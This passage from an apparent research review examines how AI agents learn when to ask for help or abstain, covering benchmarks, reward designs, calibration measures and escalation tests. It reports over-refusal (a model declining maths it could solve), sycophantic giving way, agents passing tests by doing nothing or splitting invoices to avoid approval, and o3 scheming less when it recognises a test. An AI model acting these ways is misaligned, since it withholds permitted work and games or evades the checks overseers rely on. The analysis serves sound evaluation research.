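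This reward encourages asking, but it penalises irrelevant and repeated questions. The agent with 50 questions would earn 1.2 for its four relevant ones, lose 4.6 for the others and get 0.8 for coverage, a total of −2.6. Asking nothing earns 0, and asking only the four relevant questions earns 2.0. The training reward also closes a loophole in Ask-F1, because the 150 repeats that raise that score to 78% would lose the agent another 15 points.

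*HiL-Bench* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), a short summary on the company's website, reports results from training on database and software tasks separately, with 120 tasks for practice and 30 for testing. On database tasks, Ask-F1 rose from 18% to 46% and the pass rate from 11% to 24%. On software tasks, Ask-F1 rose from 4% to 21% and the pass rate from 1% to 7%, only about two of the 30 test tasks.

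Precision and recall both improved, so the model wasn't just asking extra questions at random. The pass rate also rose, even though the model wasn't rewarded for solving the task. A model trained only on database tasks got better at asking about software, and vice versa, though these gains were smaller. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to detect uncertainty it could not resolve alone.

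Another possible explanation for the same results is that the model learned that tasks of this kind always have several gaps and that it should keep looking until it finds them. This would help with both types of task, because both have three to five gaps. It would also raise precision, since a model that expects gaps and searches for them will probably write better questions. On a task with no gaps, the model would get on with the work if the first explanation is right, but would keep asking questions if this one is.

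The results cannot distinguish between them. The 120 practice tasks and 30 test tasks make up all 150 tasks of each type, and every one is missing information. Trinh and colleagues report no trial of the trained model on complete tasks. They did run the commercial models on versions with all the information filled in, so someone could give the trained model those versions, leave the asking tool switched on and count its questions.

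Including tasks with no missing information in the training could also help. On these tasks, each question reduces the reward by 0.1, while staying silent doesn't reduce it. Suppose half of the practice tasks were complete and the model couldn't tell which. A question with a 25% chance of being relevant in the incomplete tasks would have a 12.5% chance overall, which is below the 15% needed for asking to be worthwhile. The model would get more reward if it learned to tell the two kinds of task apart.

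### Measuring abstention that nobody needed

Research on factual questions has gone further in measuring excess caution, because ordinary question sets include many questions that a model can answer. Over-refusal means declining requests that a model could properly have met. The term often describes refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous, but a model can also refuse a plain history question it would have answered correctly.

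Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) proposed an early measure of this second kind in *Alignment for Honesty*. They trained models to say "I don't know" and compared each model's answers before and after training. The over-conservativeness score is the share of questions the model got right before training that it declines afterward. The prudence score is the share it declines among questions it did not get right either before or after training. The honesty score is the average of prudence and one minus over-conservativeness.

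A model that declines every question scores 100% on both prudence and over-conservativeness, which gives it an honesty score of 50%. A model that never declines also gets 50%, so to do better, a model has to distinguish the questions it can answer from those it can't. The measure can reward this because it includes questions on which declining is wrong, while HiL-Bench has no such questions. However, its test of knowledge is rough, since a lucky guess before training counts as something the model knew.

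Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, tested how different rewards affect abstention. They used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on factual questions with retrieved documents. When "I don't know" earned −1, the same as a wrong answer, abstentions fell from about 8% of questions to almost none, as Kalai and colleagues' argument predicts.

Wei and colleagues then separated the two cases. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong one earned −1, and they set the reward for abstaining, *a*, to −0.5, 0 or 0.5. Answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right is above (1 + *a*)/2.

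| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward for abstaining from −0.5 to 0 increased the abstention rate by 8.6 percentage points. Wrong answers fell by 7.5 points and right answers by only 1.1, so the extra abstentions mostly replaced mistakes. Raising the reward from 0 to 0.5 increased abstention by another 9.7 points. Wrong answers fell by 3.6 points and right answers by 6.1, so most of these extra abstentions replaced answers that would have been right.

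Wei and colleagues call the last result excessive, but whether it is depends on how much an abstention is worth in the workplace where the model is used. Their main measure subtracts the share of wrong answers from the share of right ones and counts an abstention as zero. This supports their view, with a score of 37.2 for the neutral reward and 34.7 for the positive one. If an abstention is worth half a right answer, perhaps because a person can easily take over, the scores become 49.2 and 51.6, which puts the positive reward ahead.

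The training method helps explain why the neutral reward did not teach the model to abstain from everything. It samples several responses to the same question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. An abstention scores above average when the other responses are all wrong and below average when most of them are right, so the model learns to abstain on some questions and answer others.

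Even so, it gave up some answers it could have got right. In a second model, Qwen2.5 7B, working without documents, the neutral reward raised abstentions from 16% to 69% on average across four question sets. Wrong answers fell from 61% to 13%, and right answers from 23% to 19%. About one in twelve of the added abstentions replaced a right answer, a loss most users would probably accept.

Over-refusal was far worse with R-Tuning, a method that uses no reward. Trainers find questions that a model fails on every one of many attempts, label them "I don't know", and train the model to copy those labels along with the right answers to other questions. After Wei and colleagues trained a model this way on factual questions, it declined 91.3% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. It had solved 83.0% of them before the training.

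The reported results don't include Yang and colleagues' over-conservativeness score, but these two figures set a minimum for it. If the model had solved 83.0% of the problems and now declines 91.3%, then at least 74.3% of all the problems must be ones it had solved and now declines, so its score is at least about 90%. The model trained with the neutral reward declined 2.7%, so its score is at most about 3%.

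Part of this may be due to lost ability. Wei and colleagues trained another model to copy answers, without any "I don't know" labels. It solved only 16.3% of the same problems and declined none. The training had evidently damaged its mathematical ability, and the R-Tuned model may have suffered in the same way. If so, many of its refusals accurately reflected what it could still do.

Fixed labels can also become outdated as the model learns. Wei and colleagues gave their model an extra reward for abstaining on questions it had failed before training. Combined with the neutral reward, this produced a worse result, 32.7 instead of 37.2. They suggest that the model was still being rewarded for abstaining on questions it had since learned to answer.

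### Giving way is different from asking

A model can also leave a decision to someone else without asking anything, as when it agrees with a user at the expense of the truth, which is called sycophancy. Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, showed six models 200 hotel reviews, half of them fake, and asked which were genuine. When then asked only whether they were sure, the models changed between 4% and 11% of their answers. When told they were wrong and given the opposite view, they changed between 15.5% and 34%.

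The models were right 60% of the time at first. After the contradiction, an average of 19% of all judgements went from right to wrong and 6% went from wrong to right. On these figures, a challenge was about twice as likely to change a right answer (about a third changed) as a wrong one (15% changed).

However, the reported figures are inconsistent. Those changes imply that accuracy fell by about 13 points, but the reported accuracies fall by 6.3. Jittham also reports that "genuine" verdicts rose by an average of 12.8 points after a contradiction, but the results for the individual models average 11.2. The paper appeared in August 2026 but used much older models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its title refers to agents, but the models had no tools and only judged reviews. The study is fair evidence that these models gave way when challenged, but weak evidence of how often current agents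 do.

A model asks on its own initiative to get information, whereas it gives way in response to someone else's doubt or disagreement. An agent that asks what "inactive" means gets a definition that only the developer could supply, but it gets no new information when it abandons a correct reading of the code because the developer sounds doubtful. In Jittham's test, the message always disagreed with the model's answer, so it carried no information about the review. The model had no way to detect this, though, and the person might have known the hotel.

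If the developer says that "inactive" should mean 180 days, the agent should change course, because the definition is the developer's decision. Whether a function contains a bug is a matter of fact, so the agent should have a reason before it changes its mind.

Counting requests for help would not capture any of this, because an agent could ask rarely and still give way easily, or ask often but hold firm when it has good evidence. Jittham attributes the behaviour to training on human ratings, which can reward agreement. But the study compared models that were already trained and did not vary their rewards, so it cannot establish the cause. It also provides no evidence that rewarding requests for help makes a model more likely to give way.

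### What a model would earn by always deferring

A reward is likely to produce reflexive deference if a model can earn nearly as much by always deferring as by using judgement. In a rough comparison based on Wei and colleagues' results, the model trained with the neutral reward earned 0.37 per question on the test, while abstaining from every question would have earned 0. With a reward of 0.5 for abstaining, the trained model earned 0.52, while never answering would have earned 0.50, so judging which questions to answer gained it only 0.02 per question.

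The model still answered two thirds of the questions, because answering earned 1 on questions it usually got right, while abstaining earned 0.5. A model that couldn't tell these questions from the rest would switch to abstaining every time, as in the earlier example. If it were right 60% of the time, it would average 0.2 per question by answering everything and 0.5 by always abstaining.

The penalties proposed by Kalai and colleagues can have this effect too. At a target of 0.9, a model that is right 60% of the time but cannot tell which of its answers are right loses an average of 3 points per question by answering, so it should always abstain. Always abstaining is correct if a mistake really is as bad as the target implies. If a developer sets the target at 0.9 only to make the model look careful, users lose the 60% of answers that would have been right.

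Training a model to copy "I don't know" labels carries a different risk. The model earns nothing for solving a new kind of problem, so it doesn't learn when to stop abstaining. The maths results are consistent with this, but they come from one experiment and may partly reflect the lost ability.

The HiL-Bench reward usefully penalizes every irrelevant or repeated question, so a model that asks about everything earns much less reward than one that chooses its questions. But a model loses nothing by assuming that every task is missing information, as long as it asks good questions. To train an agent that can also work without asking, a developer using this reward would have to add tasks where the best number of questions is zero.

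## Does an AI system still ask in the right cases after training?

Suppose two coding agents face the same 100 cases, and each would get 10 wrong without help but can ask for help and does so 20 times. One asks about 8 of the 10 cases it would have gotten wrong. The other asks at random, so on average it asks about 2 of its 10. Although they ask equally often, the first agent makes 2 errors without asking for help, and the second makes 8 on average.

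With the losses from the earlier worked example, 1 for an interruption and 10 for an error, the selective agent loses 40 over the 100 cases and the random agent loses 100. The developer can't improve the random agent by changing how often it asks. It loses 100 from its 10 errors if it never asks, 100 from its 100 interruptions if it always asks, and 100 on average at any rate in between.

When a model asks for help less often after training, its threshold for asking may have moved, it may have become worse at distinguishing cases where it needs help from cases where it doesn't, or both. A developer can move the threshold back, but that won't restore the model's ability to distinguish these cases.

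### What each measure can detect

Calibration error is the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Testers group answers by stated confidence, compare each group's average confidence with the share of right answers, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that when GPT-4 gave its chosen answer to medical licensing questions a probability of about 96%, it was right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5, its predecessor, was right only 55% of the time at a similar level of confidence.

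Calibration error would not distinguish the two coding agents. If the random agent reports 90% confidence in every case, its calibration error is zero, because it is right in 90 of 100 cases. The selective agent also scores zero if it reports 60% for the 20 cases it asks about and 97.5% for the rest. Training can reduce calibration error by making a model useless. In one test in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), training on calibration error alone reduced it almost to zero, but the model was guessing and got only 25% of answers right.

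The area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve measures discrimination. It is the chance that the agent is less confident about a randomly chosen case it would get wrong than about a randomly chosen case it would get right, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The selective agent scores 0.83 and the random agent 0.5, so this measure distinguishes them.

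The risk-coverage curve also distinguishes the selective agent from the random one. Coverage is the share of cases the agent handles alone, and risk is the share of those that go wrong. At 80% coverage, the selective agent's risk is 2.5%. The random agent's risk is 10% at any coverage, so its curve is flat. Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, and a smaller area is better. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) also reports the risk at 80% and 90% coverage, which is more useful to a developer who wants the agent to handle most cases alone.

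A low curve can come from general competence, so testers need to compare it with the result of random asking. *Safety-Flag* (2026) does this for language models that moderate online content. When testers randomly excluded half of the items, Qwen2.5-32B got 13.6% of the rest wrong. When they excluded the half it was least confident about, it got 4.4% wrong. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 46.4% and 33.2%. Llama's error rate fell by more percentage points than Qwen's but by a smaller proportion, 28% compared with 68%.

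More recent commercial models can also have useful confidence. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested systems that detect fabricated citations. Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged 15.4% of genuine citations when it judged every entry, but 9.8% when testers set aside the 10% of entries it was least sure about. Setting aside uncertain entries did not help a specialised tool, bibtex-updater. Its false-alarm rate was 5.1% on all entries and 5.6% without the ones it could not verify, both lower than Claude's rates. A tool may therefore make few errors of this kind even if withholding uncertain cases doesn't reduce them. Showing how training changed a model's ability to tell when it is likely to be wrong requires comparing versions of the same model, which these tests of finished systems don't do.

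### How training inflates confidence

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of the language model Mistral-7B. One had only learned to predict text, another had also learned to copy example answers, and the third had been further trained to favour responses people prefer. The third version was badly calibrated, while the other two were better.

Rewarding correct answers can have a similar effect. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), this kind of training raised the average confidence of Qwen3-8B from about 88% to over 98%. A developer who had told the agent to ask whenever its confidence was below 90% would then have received far fewer questions, even if the agent's judgement of which cases were risky had not changed.

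The variance of its confidence also fell, from 0.006 to about 0.001. This doesn't prove that it got worse at telling risky cases from safe ones, because if the riskiest cases still have the lowest confidence, a higher cut-off will pick them out again.

Developers can reduce this kind of overconfidence after training. *Restoring Calibration* reports a calibration error of 19.5% for a preference-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B. Temperature scaling cut this to 11.3% by dividing the model's raw scores by a single number, which makes its probabilities less extreme. A further round of training designed for calibration cut it to 2.4%. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) used a small model to adjust GPT-4o's confidence and reduced its error from 21.2% to 7.0%.

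When there are only two possible answers, temperature scaling can bring an agent's stated confidence closer to its actual accuracy, but it cannot change how the cases rank by confidence. It therefore could not turn the random agent into the selective one.

### Reasoning training and unanswerable questions

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues at Meta, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. One question gives a dog's prescription in milligrams per kilogram and asks how much to give her, without stating her weight. Others are ordinary maths and science problems from which the researchers deleted everything before the final question. The datasets also include answerable questions, so a model that always abstains does badly.

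In one comparison, two reasoning models, which developers had trained to work through problems at length, abstained on unanswerable questions 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. They abstained less even on maths and science, the subjects of their training, and often invented the missing information. In a separate series of models with a published version from each stage of training, abstention fell after the stage that rewarded answers a program could check.

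A model could abstain less because its threshold for asking has risen or because it has become worse at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Some evidence suggests a higher threshold. The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer. Instructions describing when not to answer increased abstention in both reasoning and ordinary models, without significantly raising the share of abstentions that were unnecessary. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models had internal information about whether a problem was solvable but did not use it to abstain.

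However, when Kirichenko and colleagues counted doubts in the reasoning as abstentions, more of the abstentions were mistaken. This was especially true of s1, a model trained to write "Wait" and criticise its own work, so some of its apparent doubt may be habit. Kirichenko and colleagues think that better instructions are unlikely to fix a basic inability to reason about uncertainty.

The study does not include risk-coverage curves from before and after training, so it is unclear how much of the loss is due to the threshold. Its automatic judge agreed with human labels on only 88% of sampled responses. The models, which included GPT-4o and o1, are now old, so the 24% figure is better evidence of what this training can do than of how current models behave.

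### Rewarding honest confidence

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained models to state a confidence with each answer and made the reward depend on both. They scored the confidence with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe.

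Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right. If it states 70%, its expected penalty is

0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.21.

If the model states 100%, the average penalty is 0.30, and if it states 50%, the average penalty is 0.25. It therefore minimizes its average penalty by stating its actual confidence of 70%. If the penalty were the plain difference instead of its square, the average penalty would be 0.42 for stating 70% and only 0.30 for stating 100%, so the model would learn to exaggerate its confidence.

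A model trained on the Brier score alone could get a perfect score by giving answers that are sure to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues prevented this by adding 1 point for a right answer. A model that accurately states a 70% chance of being right then scores 0.70 − 0.21 = 0.49 on average, where 0.21 is the expected Brier penalty, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence scores 0. In general, a model that accurately states its chance p of being right averages p², so it scores highest by giving the answer most likely to be correct.

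This does not work with every proper scoring rule. With a logarithmic penalty, a model with a 50% chance of being right would score about −0.19 on average if it tried to answer correctly and 0 if it answered wrong on purpose.

The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on either factual questions from HotpotQA or maths problems, then tested it on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of question. In some of the HotpotQA training questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer them. "ROC area" in the table is the area under the ROC curve for the model's stated confidence.

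| Training | Right, familiar | ROC area, familiar | Calibration error, familiar | Right, unfamiliar | ROC area, unfamiliar | Calibration error, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA, correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| None | 56.1% | 0.56 | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.53 | 0.45 |
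| Maths, correctness only | 72.9% | 0.47 | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Maths, correctness and Brier | 72.7% | 0.67 | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.60 | 0.25 |

(The untrained model appears twice because each set of tests used different questions.)

After training on correctness alone, the models' stated confidence was about as informative as a coin toss. The confidence reward improved both calibration and discrimination, with little loss of accuracy on familiar questions. The benefit carried over to unfamiliar questions, but the calibration error there was still large, at 0.21. A developer who wants an agent to ask whenever its risk of error exceeds 10% can't rely on confidence figures that are off by 21 percentage points on average.

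The model trained only for correctness on HotpotQA still had some information about its mistakes. The average probability it gave to the words of its answer separated right answers from wrong ones with an ROC area of 0.72, compared with 0.50, or chance level, for its stated confidence. A developer could therefore have used these probabilities to help identify wrong answers without retraining the model. On the maths problems the probabilities reached only 0.52, but a separate classifier trained to predict the model's errors reached 0.78. The classifier was itself a full language model, so it may have noticed mistakes that the original model could not.

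Stated confidence can also be too coarse. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) notes that models use only a handful of values. If an agent states 95% in half of its cases, a cut-off has to send either all of those cases to the supervisor or none. The paper proposes training a confidence output directly instead of rewarding the confidence a model states in words.

### A model that hands over partway through

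In the system that Shaikh analysed, the smaller "junior" model can hand over to the larger "senior" one at any point in its answer. It estimates how likely its finished answer is to be right and updates that estimate with every word or word fragment. The estimate is based partly on how evenly the model spreads probability over the possible next words. Shaikh uses earlier attempts with known outcomes to learn how such signals relate to correctness, because a model can assign high probability to a wrong answer.

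The junior updates its estimated chance of success using Bayes' rule. If the estimate starts at 60%, the odds are 1.5 to 1. A signal twice as common in failed attempts as in successful ones halves the odds to 0.75 to 1, a 43% chance. The junior hands over the task when its estimate falls below the threshold.

Shaikh proves a limit on the loss caused by bad estimates. Suppose the junior decides whether to hand over using the threshold at which handing over and finishing alone have the same expected loss. Bad estimates then add, on average, at most the loss from an error multiplied by the average gap between the junior's estimate and the best estimate its signals allow. If an error causes a loss of 10 and the average gap is 5 percentage points, bad estimates add at most 0.5 per case on average.

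Shaikh calls this a result about calibration, but the gap also includes lost discrimination. The random agent's calibration error was zero, but if it had the same signals as the selective agent, its estimates were off by 12 points on average. Its excess loss was 0.6 per case, within the limit of 1.2. He recommends the Brier score as the target and treats calibration error as a warning sign, because calibration error can be low even when the estimates are poor. The Brier score, for which lower is better, does separate the two agents, at 0.090 for the random one and 0.068 for the selective one.

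In a simulation, Shaikh made some failing attempts produce the same signals as successful ones. When 30% of the failures were disguised this way, the system's accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The junior also handed over 37% of cases instead of 47%, so a supervisor would have received fewer requests just as the system became less reliable. No threshold based on those signals could separate the disguised failures from real successes.

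The real-model check used two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, a junior and a senior, on 257 programming tasks. Alone, the junior solved 62.3% and the senior 80.9%. The ROC area of the junior's estimate rose from 0.51 to 0.76 as it wrote its answer, so waiting gave it better information about whether to hand over. With a fixed threshold, the junior handed over 37% of tasks, on average 29% of the way through, and the pair solved 74.7%. Handing over the same share at random would have solved about 69%, so choosing which tasks to hand over added between five and six percentage points.

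Even perfect choices would have brought the total to only 83.3%, because both models failed on 43 of the tasks. The check covered one pair of models and one set of tasks, and Shaikh had tuned the threshold. It also did not test his prediction that the benefit shrinks as calibration gets worse, so only the proof and the simulation support it.

### When a threshold can be reset

If a trained model makes fewer mistakes when it abstains, it may have become better at choosing when to abstain or better at answering. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, separated these effects by comparing methods at the same coverage. They trained three models with the reward scheme Wei and colleagues had used for abstention. For comparison, they withheld the lowest-confidence answers from the original, unchanged models.

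The trained models had a lower risk. Of the questions they declined, 84.3% were ones the original models would have got wrong. The figure was 84.6% when the researchers withheld the original models' answers using semantic entropy, a method that samples several answers to a question and measures how much their meanings differ. It was only 59.5% with a cruder signal, the average probability of the words in the answer. The trained models' advantage over semantic entropy therefore came from answering more questions correctly, since the two were almost equally good at choosing when to abstain.

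Changing how often the trained models abstained was also difficult. Zhang and colleagues retrained them with rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 for abstaining, but the share of questions they answered varied by less than five percentage points in eight of nine combinations of model and question set. In the ninth, Llama 3.1 8B answered more questions about less common facts when abstaining earned more. Wei and colleagues had found a much larger effect in the expected direction when the same model could consult documents. Zhang and colleagues' models had to answer from memory, which may explain some of the difference.

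When a model responds "I don't know" instead of giving an answer, the developer has no answer to release. A cut-off applied outside the model can therefore make it answer less often, but not more often. The model may be excellent at distinguishing questions it can answer correctly from those it can't, even though the developer cannot easily change its threshold for answering.

Zhang and colleagues instead trained models only for correct answers and decided afterwards which answers to withhold. The training raised accuracy by between 2.4 and 5.9 percentage points but often weakened the models' own confidence signals, especially in Llama. A probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, largely kept its ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones when the researchers refitted it after training. When both methods answered the same share of questions, this approach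 had an error rate 1.5 percentage points lower on average than Wei and colleagues' method, though it did better in only 17 of 27 comparisons. All the models were small, and the tests used factual questions. They did not measure whether an agent that doesn't know what "inactive" means would also notice that someone else must supply the definition.

If an agent asks for help half as often after training, its developer could run the old and new versions on the same tasks with asking switched off and compare each version's confidence with its results. If the new version's confidence still separates its failures from its successes, a new confidence cut-off for asking can restore useful requests for help. If it doesn't, a refitted probe or disagreement among repeated answers may still separate them. If no available signal does, the developer needs to retrain the agent or give it better information,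 because changing the cut-off would only make it ask more or less often at random.

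## Can an AI agent pass an escalation test without good judgement?

An agent may pass an escalation test because it noticed which cases needed a person. It may also pass because the test gives marks for doing nothing, because it learned in training to respond to a cue that happens to earn marks, or because it recognised the test and behaved better than it does in ordinary work. All four can produce the same score, but the developer would have to fix a different problem in each of the last three.

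### Marks for doing nothing

The company Sierra launched τ-bench in June 2024 to test customer-service agents. In each task, a language model plays a customer of an airline or a shop, and the agent must follow that business's rules while it looks up and changes records. Some customers want something the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent should check the ticket and refuse.

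Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. The scoring program compares the database at the end of the conversation with the expected one, and sometimes also checks the agent's replies for required text. When the right response is a refusal, the expected database is the one the agent started with, so an agent that never opened the customer's record also matches it.

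Several capable models did worse than an agent that does nothing, which passes 19 of the 50 public airline tasks. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) tested 14 models on these tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 54%, but GPT-5 at medium effort passed 30% (15 tasks) and o3 passed 20%. GPT-5 therefore failed at least four tasks that it would have passed by doing nothing, presumably because it changed records that should have stayed the same according to the answer key. A task that an agent can pass by doing nothing may therefore be informative, but only when the agent fails it.

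Requiring consistency makes the problem worse. τ-bench also reports the share of tasks that an agent solves in every one of several attempts. An agent that does nothing scores 38% on this measure, however many attempts there are. Real agents' results vary much more between attempts. *MemComposer* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a small model on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the benchmark's 2025 successor. The model succeeded in 32.5% of attempts but solved only 10% of the tasks in all four attempts.

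### How a hand-over is scored

Agents in τ-bench can also transfer a customer to a human. In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, Shim, Song and colleagues (2025) counted eight tasks out of 165 in which a transfer is the intended answer. A transfer presumably changes nothing in the database, so a program that checks only the database gives it the same mark as a refusal or an empty reply. The table shows the consequences for two imaginary customers who want refunds.

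| What the agent does with every customer | Ticket is non-refundable | Ticket is refundable |
|---|---|---|
| Checks the ticket, then refuses or refunds | Pass | Pass |
| Hands over without looking | Pass | Fail |
| Returns an empty reply | Pass | Fail |
| Refunds without looking | Fail | Pass |

If an agent handed every airline customer to a human without reading the request, it would pass the same 38% of tasks as the silent agent. It would at least fail the rest, because τ-bench, unlike HiL-Bench, includes tasks that an agent can finish without help. But the score would not show that the agent failed because it deferred too much.

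Shim and colleagues also found that agents hand over for doubtful reasons. They made the simulated customers harder to deal with and ran 60 τ-bench tasks four times each, for 240 conversations in each condition.

| Simulated customers | Transfers by GPT-4.1-mini | Transfers by GLM-4.5 | Transfers by DeepSeek-Chat-v3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 17 | 16 | 27 |
| Also asked for unavailable services | 58 | 39 | 78 |
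| Impatient | 87 | 54 | 75 |

An agent has some reason to transfer a customer to a person when the customer asks for an unavailable service. Impatience does not change what the customer needs, yet GPT-4.1-mini transferred impatient customers five times as often as cooperative ones. The simulated customers lost patience only after the agent had reported a failure or taken too long, so their impatience was some evidence of a problem. But the agents must often have had the same problems with calm customers and carried on without transferring them.

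A real company might want angry customers to reach a person, but the benchmark cannot measure whether a transfer was wise. Shim and colleagues removed the transfer option and the eight tasks from their main experiments. That made sense for comparing how agents cope with difficult customers, but it means their main results provide no evidence about escalation.

### Whether the benchmark has been corrected

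Several groups have repaired τ-bench, mostly by fixing wrong answers. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) released a corrected version, τ-Bench Verified, in *SABER*. In one airline task, the original answer key had the agent send a $150 certificate for a delayed flight. The airline's policy allows this only after the agent has changed or cancelled the booking, and the customer wanted neither. The corrected key has the agent look up the customer's details and change nothing. This is the right answer, but it creates one more task that a silent agent would pass if graded on the database alone.

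Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page describes a cleaned version of the airline tasks that keeps only 26 of the 50. The reasons it lists for dropping the other 24 are wrong answer keys, contradictions of policy, unclear descriptions and dates in the past. None of these reasons is that an agent can pass the task by doing nothing.

In *𝜏³-Bench*, Sierra has since announced its own corrections to the airline, retail and telecom tasks, along with tighter scoring criteria. According to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*, this version dates from March 2026, and the maintainers now mark the original as outdated. The announcement does not mention the do-nothing agent, and Sierra scores the new banking tasks by whether the agent made the correct updates to the database. The update therefore removes many wrong answers, but it is unclear how much an agent can still score by doing nothing. Zhu and colleagues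 recommend that benchmark makers publish a do-nothing agent's score, which would show this.

Researchers have kept using the original. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes the database check as capturing both whether the agent understood the task and whether it took the correct actions. That is reasonable when a record has to change, but the check captures neither when the right answer is to change nothing.

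The score matters more when it is used as a training reward. Xie and colleagues used success on τ²-bench to train a model that chooses which records of past attempts an agent should see. They label some of these attempts "fake passes" and separate them from real successes, but the label does not change the recorded outcome. The training reward depends on whether the agent passes, so a new fake pass would presumably earn as much as a real success.

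### Learning a cue instead of a judgement

During training, a model can learn to use any feature that correlates with reward. The HiL-Bench model may have learned that every task has missing information, and a model trained against an automatic judge may learn to write longer answers. In escalation, the feature could be a word in the request, the size of a payment or a phrase that the scorer rewards.

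Automatic scoring offers plenty of such cues. Zhu and colleagues examined CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack websites. One check counted the command SLEEP in the database log as evidence that the agent had carried out a delay-based attack. An agent could pass by putting the command anywhere in its query, even if the command never ran. This flaw inflated measured performance by 32.5%. In WebArena, a test of web browsing, a language model acting as judge accepted an empty reply when the expected answer was "N/A". A judge that gave marks for "I'd like to confirm before I proceed" would have a similar weakness.

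These examples show what can earn a passing score, but nobody had trained the agents on the scores. Shim and colleagues come closer to showing what training on successes can leave out. They trained small models on 1,308 successful booking conversations with cooperative customers. After training, one model, Qwen2.5-3B, repeated a look-up 0.07 times per conversation when customers were cooperative and 1.86 times when they also asked for services it could not provide, requests it should have declined. Models without this training showed the same fault to a lesser degree.

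A hypothetical example with a simple rule illustrates how a cue can replace judgement. A company tells its agent to escalate any payment above $1,000, and scores it by counting the payments above that limit that it makes without approval. The agent handles 100 invoices, 20 of them above $1,000. Four of the large invoices and two of the small ones contain an error.

| How the agent works | Requests for approval | Payments above $1,000 without approval | Errors in invoices it did not escalate |
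|---|---|---|---|
| Splits each large invoice into smaller payments | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Escalates every large invoice unread | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| Reads every invoice and escalates the large ones and any that look wrong | 22 | 0 | 0 |

All three agents get a perfect score. The agent that splits invoices pays an $1,800 bill as two payments of $900, so the log never contains a payment that needs approval. The agent doesn't have to intend to avoid approval. If some practice attempts happened to pay in instalments, finished sooner and broke none of the rules being scored, training would make instalments more likely.

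The agent that escalates large invoices without reading them has done exactly what the company asked, but its score is not evidence of judgement. Its manager receives 20 requests and isn't told which four contain an error. The agent that read the invoices, by contrast, could tell her that a supplier's bank details have changed since last month.

The rule also misclassifies some payments. Suppose a request costs $10 of the manager's time and a mistaken payment loses the whole amount. A $200 invoice with a 10% chance of error has an expected loss of $20, so the agent should ask about it. A $5,000 rent payment with a 0.1% chance of error has an expected loss of only $5, so the agent shouldn't ask. The company may still prefer a fixed limit because it is easy to audit, but an agent's obedience to that limit doesn't show that it could judge when to ask without one.

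### Behaving differently in a test

An agent could also have good judgement about when to ask but use it only when it recognises a test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained OpenAI's o3 to reason about written principles before acting, to reduce covert actions such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. Across 26 evaluations unlike the training tasks, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

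The models' written reasoning often mentioned that someone might be testing them. The researchers found causal evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions and that unawareness increased them, so they could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the models recognising the tests. The study measured covert actions rather than requests for help, but an escalation score could also partly reflect a model recognising the test.

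With invented numbers, suppose an agent asks about 90% of the cases that would go wrong when it recognises a test and 40% when it does not. If it recognises 60% of the tests, its measured rate is

0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 40% = 70%.

In ordinary work, the agent asks for help in 40% of the cases that would otherwise go wrong, if it never mistakes that work for a test. Out of ten such cases, the developer expects three silent errors but gets six. Separating the test results by whether the agent mentioned being tested would help only if the agent always wrote down its suspicion that it was being tested.

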